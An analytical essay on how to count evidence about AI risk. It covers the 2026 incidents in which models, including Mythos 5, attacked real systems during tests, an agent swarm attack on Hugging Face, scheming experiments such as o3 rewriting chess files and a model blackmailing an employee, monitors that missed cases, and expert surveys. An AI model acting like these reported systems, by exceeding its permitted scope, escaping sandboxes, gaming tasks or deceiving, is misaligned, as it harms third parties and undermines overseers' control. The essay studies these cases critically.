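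Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the common cause changes what the cases mean. In her view, four developers separately losing control of four models would be evidence about capability, whereas one misconfigured test environment is evidence about how suppliers are managed. Her argument holds for the claim that AI developers generally fail to isolate their tests, for which the four companies' cases are close to a single observation. They count for slightly more because each company also failed to notice the open connection, and those failures may have been partly separate.

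Under the AIID's rules, editors would probably still record several linked incidents, because the cases involve different models and victims. This suits an archive, but an assessor who used the number of incidents as evidence about isolation would count one misconfiguration several times.

### What the models did with the open connection

The misconfiguration let the models reach the internet, but it doesn't explain what they did there. Anthropic's four incidents involved four models and seven runs, and the models behaved differently from one another.

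Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs of the same test, so there are more runs than incidents. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it found out otherwise. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary, and carried on. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

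Because the models had the same kind of opening, these differences are evidence about the models themselves. Anthropic examined the differences by restarting models from points in the original records and changing the information the models saw. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to go ahead with the attack when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised it. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

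The restarts also showed that a single run is weak evidence of how a model will behave. When restarted from the point where it had stopped its attack, the research model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Gemini's three stops are encouraging, but they would be much stronger evidence if repeated runs gave the same result.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because its models had often called the internet a simulation. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. The newer explanation counts against Constantin's view that a model acting aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is only doing what the exercise required. However, in both accounts Anthropic is assessing its own products. METR has agreed to investigate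 the incidents independently.

The cases share more than the open connection. Anthropic's models were all running without their usual protective filters, on tasks that required them to attack something, with no stated limit on which systems they could target. Google's first case, like the Opus 4.7 case, involved a fictional company with a real namesake, so the two may have come from the same exercise. Together the cases are good evidence that models from several developers will sometimes attack real systems in this situation, but much weaker evidence about what the same models do in other situations.

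### Actions, runs and agents

In a separate case, the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. It ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, all in 10 of the runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI tested seven models, and that 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's actions therefore occurred in the other nine runs.

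The 19 actions are a poor measure of how often models misbehave, because a single run can include several. Models took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. If AISI had divided the runs equally, each model would have had about 17, and Mythos 5 would have taken unsanctioned action in about half of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%, and the other five models in none.

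Even the runs may not be fully separate, since some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The tasks also varied little. AISI's summary describes one challenge, while its technical paper, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, describes two. According to the paper, the attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

The attack on Hugging Face is a more extreme example. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined it. But the agents worked in one set-up and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so they could copy one another. The attack therefore counts as only one event when estimating how often such attacks happen. The proportion that joined is evidence of how readily agents follow others into an attack, but a second test with a different set-up would add far more evidence than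 another 700 agents in the same one.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) presented AISI's findings as part of "a growing string of disclosures". The disclosures fall into three groups based on how the models reached the internet.

| | Irregular's tests | Hugging Face attack | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models reached the internet | Misconfiguration | They broke out of an isolated test | AISI gave them access |
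| Developers whose models were involved | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| When it happened | From January 2026 | July 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| How the public learned of it | Separate announcements by four companies | OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's report |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also separates AISI's case from the misconfiguration cases. Mythos 5 appears in both, but the evaluators and causes differed, so these are two fairly separate observations of that model behaving recklessly on the live internet. They give less support to claims about AI systems in general, because other models in the same tests did much better.

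### Experiments on deceptive behaviour

Researchers can choose an experiment's conditions and repeat it. Many recent experiments look for "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Lessons from a Chimp*.

In one experiment, models played against a strong chess program and could alter the files that recorded the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. In another, researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. Later in their paper, Summerfield and colleagues reverse this figure and write that the models failed to mention the hint 20% to 30% of the time, which would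 mean they mentioned it 70% to 80% of the time. In a third, a model acting as an assistant in a fictional company discovered an employee's affair and used it to blackmail him.

In newer experiments from Anthropic's 2026 study of its own incidents, an automated auditor placed eight Claude models in simulated versions of the situations that had gone wrong. One scenario was a hacking exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted area, and Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the models had coding tasks they could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. A third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

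| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged it to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. This variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, which suggests that training can make such attacks more likely.

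Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst across all the scenarios, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. A model's result in one scenario is a poor guide to its result in another. The correlation between the first two columns of figures is about 0.2, and without Mythos 5 it is slightly negative. Eight models are too few to measure a correlation well, but if results carry over so weakly between scenarios that share a developer, an auditor and a purpose, they may not carry over to ordinary work.

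Running one scenario many times cannot solve this problem. If a tester runs k scenarios m times each, then

variance of the average rate = (variance between scenarios) / k + (variance within a scenario) / (k × m)

Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time on average, and its rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance between scenarios is 0.2² = 0.04, and the average variance within a scenario is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.17. With 150 runs of a single scenario, the estimate of the model's average rate has a standard error of about 20 points. With ten runs of each of 15 scenarios, the standard error is about 6 points. A tester who treated the 150 runs of one scenario as independent samples of the model's behaviour would report a standard error of less than 4 points.

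### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at AISI, think much research on scheming repeats the mistakes of the 1970s, when several teams believed they had taught apes to use language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace was at first as hopeful as the others about his chimpanzee, Nim. He then recorded every session and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim's signs, so the apparent language was an artefact of the testing.

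Critics make four objections to the research on scheming. Much of it relies on striking anecdotes. Many studies lack a hypothesis and a proper control condition. Few have a clear theory of what would count as scheming. And researchers often describe the results in language that assumes the models have beliefs and intentions.

In a widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested using the hiring site and had to operate the browser because the model could not.

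The criticism about controls matters most for weighing the evidence. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. A model that tended to hide its abilities would do this, but so would one that only followed instructions, so the likelihood ratio for a tendency to hide abilities is close to 1. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing alarming results with a harmless cover story. A model given conflicting instructions about shutting itself down may waver just as it would if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend. If so, the shutdown result is evidence about how models handle conflicting instructions rather than about a wish to survive.

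The scorer can also be a problem. The chess study also counted an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the finding about o3, because bad play doesn't explain why a model rewrites the board in 74% of games.

Summerfield and colleagues also point out that most of the studies come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI to arrive soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited had passed formal peer review. Ten papers from such a group may share habits of design and interpretation, so they are weaker evidence than ten papers from unconnected researchers. This is a reason to give less weight to the number of papers, but it does not refute any of them.

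Defenders of the experiments can fairly reply that some of the studies claim very little. One study, in which a model hid its insider trading from a manager, called its result "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how common such behaviour is. An artificial scenario can also reveal a real weakness, just as a staged crash can reveal a weakness in a car. Summerfield and colleagues themselves think that scheming is possible in principle, but they object to the quality of the evidence.

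The 2026 incidents support another reply to Summerfield and colleagues, who compare a model to an actor whose conduct on stage is no guide to his conduct elsewhere. This comparison is less reassuring when a model can mistake the real world for the stage. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while stating that they were simulated, and the harm to its victims would be the same even if it had been playing a part.

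Anthropic's newer work also partly addresses the criticism about controls by changing one feature of a situation and measuring the effect. It still uses descriptive words such as "recklessness", which Summerfield and colleagues might reasonably question.

### From tests to ordinary use

The chess, hint and blackmail experiments and Anthropic's simulations look quite different, but using any of them to predict harm requires assuming that behaviour in constructed tests carries over to ordinary use. If that shared assumption is false, they all lose most of their weight as evidence of future harm, though they still show what models can do under certain conditions.

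There are good reasons to doubt the premise. The blackmail researchers acknowledged that they had blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Anthropic says its auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, and that it does not know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task, arise in real use. In every run of its hacking exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment fake in 76% of such runs, and only the people or organisations it met in the other 24%. The models were right about this, so the results do not establish how they would behave if they believed everything was real.

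The 2026 incidents only partly avoid this problem. They happened on the real internet, but during tests in which the models had been told to attack something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where customers are not asking for a cyberattack and there are more safeguards. An assessor who treats incidents and experiments as two independent lines of evidence should note that both depend here on the premise that behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use. An incident in which a deployed AI agent harmed someone while doing routine work would not depend on that premise, and a few such incidents could add more evidence than many further tests.

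### When tests find nothing

A test that finds no misbehaviour also depends on shared premises. The scenario must include the conditions that cause misbehaviour, the scorer must detect it when it occurs, and the model must not behave better because it detects the test.

Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in the incidents, because Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it later ran some of its new monitors on the records, those that judge a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The scan of 481 million records used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. If Claude models share a blind spot, the reviewer could miss the same things as the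 model under review.

Evidence on whether models recognise tests is harder to interpret. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models could reliably distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary conversations, but they object that sorting other people's transcripts is different from a model knowing that it is currently being tested. Recognising a test could also bias the results in either direction. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will look safer than it is, while one that does harm because it recognises a simulation will look more dangerous.

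When several laboratories run the same type of test on a model and find no problems, their results are not fully independent evidence that the model is safe. An unsafe model that could recognise every test of that type and behave well in it would pass however often the test was repeated and whoever ran it. A different kind of check, such as monitoring real use, might expose the model.

### A checklist for counting observations

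Before entering a set of incidents or experiments as separate observations, an assessor can compare them on seven points.

| Point to compare | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Do the results come from the same model or close relatives? | Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's tests |
| Developer | Did one company train all the models? | Anthropic made all eight models in its simulations |
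| Evaluator | Did one organisation build or run the tests? | Irregular built the tests in which four developers' models caused breaches |
| Scenario | Do the tests share a task, instructions or a cover story? | Google's first case and the Opus 4.7 case both involved a fictional company with a real namesake |
| Scorer | Who or what decided that a result counted? | The chess study counted unexpected moves as possible hacks |
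| Cause | Would one fault have produced all the results? | A misconfiguration opened the connection in all of Irregular's cases |
| Reporting route | Why did people learn of these cases and not others? | Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made a disclosure |

A match on one of these points matters only if it could make the results agree even when the claim is false. The Meta and Google breaches had the same evaluator and the same cause, so they count as little more than one observation for a claim about how well developers isolate their tests. The shared cause matters much less for a claim that more than one company's models will attack a real system when they get the chance, because an open connection alone would not make a well-behaved model attack anyone.

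## Expert surveys and what they add to the other evidence

Assessors can easily miscount experts who agree about a risk as independent sources of evidence, just as they can with incidents. In a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, about half of 1,489 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10% or more. These researchers had published at the same few venues and read many of the same papers. Some probably based their answers on trends and arguments that an assessor has already counted.

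### What the surveys asked and found

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for the latest round, held in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for that round and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

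In the best-known question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very high figures. Across this question and two variants of it, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

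The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. These dates depend partly on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski explains that respondents give pairs of years and probabilities (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024). An analyst must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement.

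The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that agreement happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

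The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it never happens this century. Someone with exactly the median expert's views would reach an overall probability of 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which would be between 2050 and 2065, the year for which the median expert gave 75%.

In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

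| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That figure is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

FRI's 10% figure for 2100 is the same as AI Impacts' median, but the two do not confirm each other. FRI's figure assumes rapid AI progress, while AI Impacts' does not. The surveys also count different outcomes. Only FRI would count an AI-caused pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity before civilisation recovered, and only AI Impacts would count an AI takeover that killed few people.

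To turn FRI's two rows into one overall risk, an assessor needs the probability of each scenario. An earlier FRI figure could be mistaken for one of these, because FRI originally reported it as a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030. FRI corrected the wording after a critic pointed out, in the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose this scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose something else.

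Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

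The answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI systems to remain tools without goals also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and put more weight on safety research. Someone's answer about goals therefore helps predict their other answers.

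### Wording and selection

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote to defend the surveys she leads, shows how much the wording matters. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question. Those who read about AI advances in general gave a median of 5%, while those who read about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gave 10%. A catastrophe due to loss of control is one kind of catastrophe due to AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. No individual was inconsistent, since each person saw only one version, but the groups were similar enough that a real difference of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap.

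The effect on timing is larger. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation would be fully automatable, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Such machines could presumably do every job, so at least one of the two dates is a poor guide to what the respondents believe.

Grace also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual format. Grace doubts that her own respondents meant such tiny numbers. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the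 subject give answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result. Her point about rounding is persuasive, but the experiment still gives reason to doubt that people have a settled probability in mind before they are asked.

People who fear AI may also be more likely to answer. But the invitations did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result. Selection could still distort it in other ways. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

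Surveys with weaker safeguards can give very different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. An article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, describes interviews with current and former employees of AI laboratories, one of whom puts the chance of extinction at about half. The non-profit Palisade Research found the interviewees largely through its own contacts and says that they are not a representative sample. SMARTmania also reports the median of 10% from AI Impacts' survey, which is the same survey that Portfolio covers.

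Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. A question about people's main concern doesn't measure how likely they think that outcome is. Someone can consider a 10% risk of catastrophe very serious and still worry more about fake news, which is already here.

### How many independent experts a survey is worth

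Decision theorists have worked out how much precision is lost when sources share their errors. In Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, the loss can be remarkably large, and each further source can quickly become almost worthless. A simple case shows why. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity and an assessor averages their answers. Each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The error of the average then has

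variance = rσ² + (1 − r)σ² / n

The second term is the part of the error that is peculiar to each expert, and it shrinks as more experts join. The first term is the part they share, which averaging cannot reduce. The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ² / m, and setting the two variances equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

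| Number of experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent experts, and a hundred with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.3. Even with a correlation of 0.1, AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents are worth only 9.94. Adding the 2,778 people from the 2023 survey would raise that to 9.98 if their errors had the same correlation.

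These numbers describe how well a survey reveals the truth. A survey can measure what experts think far more precisely. If 51% of 1,489 respondents give a probability of at least 10%, the true share among similar researchers is probably between 48% and 54%. Shared errors do not widen that range, because it describes what researchers believe, whether or not they are right.

Suppose a single expert's odds are typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the pooled answer is 10%. If the errors of all 1,580 experts were independent, a typical error in the pooled answer would put the correct figure between about 9.5% and 10.5%. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.1, the range would be 5% to 19%, and with a correlation of 0.6 it would be 2% to 40%.

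The formula assumes that the experts are equally precise, that every pair's errors have the same correlation, and that the errors average zero. If a whole profession is too optimistic, the average of its estimates will be too. The formula also needs a scale on which averaging makes sense, such as log odds for small probabilities.

Experts often fall into camps, so the correlation between their errors varies from pair to pair. Suppose there are two camps of 50 people, with a correlation of 0.6 within each camp and none between them. Together, the 100 people provide as much information as about 3.3 independent experts. Adding another 50 people to each camp would hardly change this number, but adding a third camp of the same kind would raise it to about 4.9. An assessor with time for a few more interviews should therefore look for people who learned about the subject in a different way.

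Researchers can measure r where they know the right answers. Over many questions, let V be the average squared error of individual forecasters and A the squared error of their average. Rearranging the variance formula gives

r = (nA / V − 1) / (n − 1)

For example, if averaging 100 forecasters removes only 60% of the squared error, then A / V is 0.4 and r is about 0.39. Nobody can calculate r this way for human extinction. The spread of answers to a single question can't be used to estimate it either, because a shared error shifts all the answers by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI's report on its panel, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty, but neither half measures the experts' shared error.

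Shorter forecasts about AI suggest that the common error is substantial. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey, also reports benchmark results ahead of what most of the panel had expected. Errors about the speed of progress need not carry over to the danger, but FRI's experts think that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. If they still underestimate the speed of progress, their overall estimates of the risk are probably too low for the same reason.

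### Why experts make the same mistakes

Experts' answers can be correlated for several reasons, which call for different corrections. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) uses the example of two doctors who give a patient the same diagnosis. The doctors may have looked at the same test results, had similar training, or talked to each other. Experiments suggest people are fairly good at allowing for similar training but tend to overlook the redundancy when experts have used the same evidence.

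All three causes affect AI researchers. They see the same benchmark scores, learn from similar courses and textbooks, and discuss the subject at conferences and online. Their views on risk can also influence their choice of work. Someone who fears a catastrophe has a reason to go into AI safety, while someone who thinks the danger is negligible has less reason to avoid building more powerful systems. Field's survey asked respondents whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, and most came from a single fellowship programme, Field's own, so their agreement is unsurprising.

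In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett tests for dependence by this lack of surprise. He says one opinion depends completely on another if learning the second would let you predict the first with certainty, in which case the first adds nothing. In his main example, Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of other people judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider both equally likely, because after hearing one person who uses the strut method, she already knows what the others will say.

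Millions of people can reach the same conclusion without copying one another or ever meeting. Two AI researchers could similarly agree because both correctly applied the same standard argument. To detect this, it would be better to ask how surprising it would have been if they had disagreed than to ask whether they had talked.

Jennifer Lackey, whom Barnett is answering, thinks dependent opinions often add evidence. Suppose Chad copies an exam answer from Beth. If he first checks her working, or at least makes sure that she is good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Barnett can accept this, because Chad's agreement was not certain in advance if he might have rejected Beth's answer. Similarly, an AI researcher who repeats a famous colleague's estimate adds evidence if they tried to find fault with it first, but not if they are only being polite, and a survey records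 the same number either way.

Formal models can handle a few dependent sources. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others, and an analyst attaches probabilities to the arrows. Pilditch and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks fail once the sources belong to even a small social network, and that more computing power alone would not fix this.

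Part of the difficulty is that the arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, while conversations often do. A researcher might mention a worry to a colleague, who passes it on to a third person, who later brings it up with her as though it were news. An assessor could try to draw a separate arrow for each conversation, but would need to know who spoke to whom and in what order. Studying the experts in pairs does not solve the problem either, because two people who have never spoken may both have taken their view from someone outside the survey.

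### What experts know beyond the other evidence

Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 1 to 9 for some claim about AI risk. She updates on a capability trend with a likelihood ratio of 2, then finds an expert survey that would have a ratio of 4 if it were her only evidence. If the experts based their view partly on the same trend, the trend may account for a factor of 2 in the survey's ratio, leaving only a factor of 2 to add. The correct odds are then 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Counting both at full strength would give odds of 8 to 9, or about 47%.

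Survey dates can rule out some of the overlap. AI Impacts' latest respondents answered in December 2024, so the incidents of 2026 cannot have influenced them. FRI's questions about catastrophe closed on 10 June 2026, before the first disclosures in July. But FRI's panel had certainly thought about METR's time horizon, since FRI asked the panel to forecast it in April and May. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model while the survey was still open. An assessor who already relies on METR's trend should not treat this panel's view of AI progress as a separate line of evidence.

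FRI also collects forecasters' written reasons, which help identify the rest of the overlap. Some forecasters who expected an early government ban on releasing an AI system cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Anyone who had already counted that decision as evidence would know to give those forecasts less weight. AI Impacts' headline figures come without such reasons. The rise in its median from 5% to 10% may be a response to visible progress during 2024. If so, counting it alongside a trend that covers the same year would count that progress twice.

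Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) concerns a similar overlap between experts and the arguments that persuaded them. If a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager each make a surprising claim about rocks, it is reasonable to trust the geologist more. But if both explain their reasons in full and the listener can check every step, their credentials should matter much less. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the truth affects how good the available arguments are, and the arguments affect what experts believe. For someone who already knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief carries no further information:

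P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

Yudkowsky accepts that this principle never holds completely in practice. A good expert is more likely to know of evidence against the argument, and a listener cannot make up for this by studying only the evidence that the expert mentions. Judging whether a step in the argument is sound may also take years of experience. In AI, for example, company researchers may have seen unpublished results, and someone who has trained large models may have a better sense of how training goes wrong than she can put into words. The principle also assumes that the experts have considered the argument.

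Field's table shows that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Field's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, which does not fit the table. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suspects that unfamiliarity lowers concern, but people who are already worried may read more about safety.

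An assessor who has already weighed the theoretical arguments therefore faces a trade-off. Safety researchers' views probably overlap a great deal with those arguments, while other researchers' views overlap less but may rest on little more than a general impression of the field. AI Impacts' finding that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else involves a similar trade-off. It helps to show that campaigners did not distort the survey, but it also makes it harder to believe that the median reflects special knowledge.

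Grace calls the survey numbers rough estimates and says they are useful because they disprove the common assertion that nobody who works in AI is worried. They are strong evidence against that assertion because it is about what researchers think.

### When to make a pooled forecast more extreme

Averaging forecasts can also waste information. Suppose two doctors begin with even odds that a patient has a disease. One sees a blood test, the other sees a scan, and each arrives at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The average is 70%, but if the tests are conditionally independent, someone who knew both results would put the odds at 49 to 9, or about 84%. Moving a pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1 in this way is called extremising.

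If both doctors had relied only on the same blood test, 70% would already be correct. If half of each doctor's evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, came from a test they had both seen, the correct figure would be about 78%. The more information experts share, the less an assessor should extremise.

Whether combining experts' estimates should raise or lower the probability depends on where the experts started. Suppose two experts each give a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Squaring the odds, as in the doctors' case, would give 1.2%, but that is right only if both experts started from even odds. If each started at 1% and moved up to 10% because of separate evidence, each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, and their combined estimate should be 55%. If each started at 30% and moved down to 10% because of separate evidence, their combined estimate should be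 about 3%.

Surveys rarely ask experts what probability they held before seeing the evidence, so an assessor usually cannot tell whether a median of 10% should move up or down. She can at least rule out the assumption that the experts' information is entirely separate, because if ten experts had each moved from 1% to 10% on independent evidence, the combined odds would be more than 200 million to 1 in favor of catastrophe. AI researchers mostly work from the same published results and well-known arguments, so there is little reason to move their pooled answer far in either direction. There would be more reason to move the answer of a small group whose members had seen different evidence, such as a company's private test results, a government's intelligence about cyberattacks and an insurer's record of claims.

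## Calculating the joint weight of lines that share a premise

When several lines of evidence for a claim that is either true or false share a premise, their joint weight depends mainly on how likely the premise is to be true. The effective number of sources does not give this weight.

Suppose three laboratories find that AI systems break rules in their experiments, and someone cites the results as evidence that such systems will do serious harm. All three results support that conclusion only on the premise that behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use. If that premise is false, the laboratories could have obtained the same results from systems that would never harm anyone in practice.

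### A formula for a shared premise

Let K be the shared premise and k the probability that it is true. A line of evidence "appears" when an experiment, trend or argument comes out in favour of the claim. The simplest version of the calculation makes four assumptions:

- K is independent of the claim, so learning whether K is true would not by itself change the probability of the claim.
- If K is true, each line appears with probability a when the claim is true and with a smaller probability b when it is false.
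- If K is false, each line appears with probability a whether or not the claim is true, as an artefact.
- Once we fix both K and the claim, the lines are conditionally independent.

If the claim is true, each line appears with probability a whatever the state of K, so all n lines appear with probability aⁿ. If the claim is false, the lines can still all appear in two ways. With probability k the premise is true, and n separate errors produce the lines with probability bⁿ. With probability 1 − k the premise is false, and the artefact produces them with probability aⁿ. Therefore

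joint ratio = aⁿ / (k × bⁿ + (1 − k) × aⁿ)

Dividing the top and bottom by aⁿ gives

joint ratio = 1 / (k × (b/a)ⁿ + 1 − k)

Since b is smaller than a, (b/a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as lines accumulate, so the joint ratio approaches 1 / (1 − k) but never exceeds it.

The next table uses a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and k = 0.5, and starts from a 20% probability for the claim.

| Lines that appear | Joint ratio | Ratio if multiplied as independent | Probability of the claim | Probability of K |
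|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.56 | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.97 | 4.10 | 33% | 18% |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | 33% | 17% |

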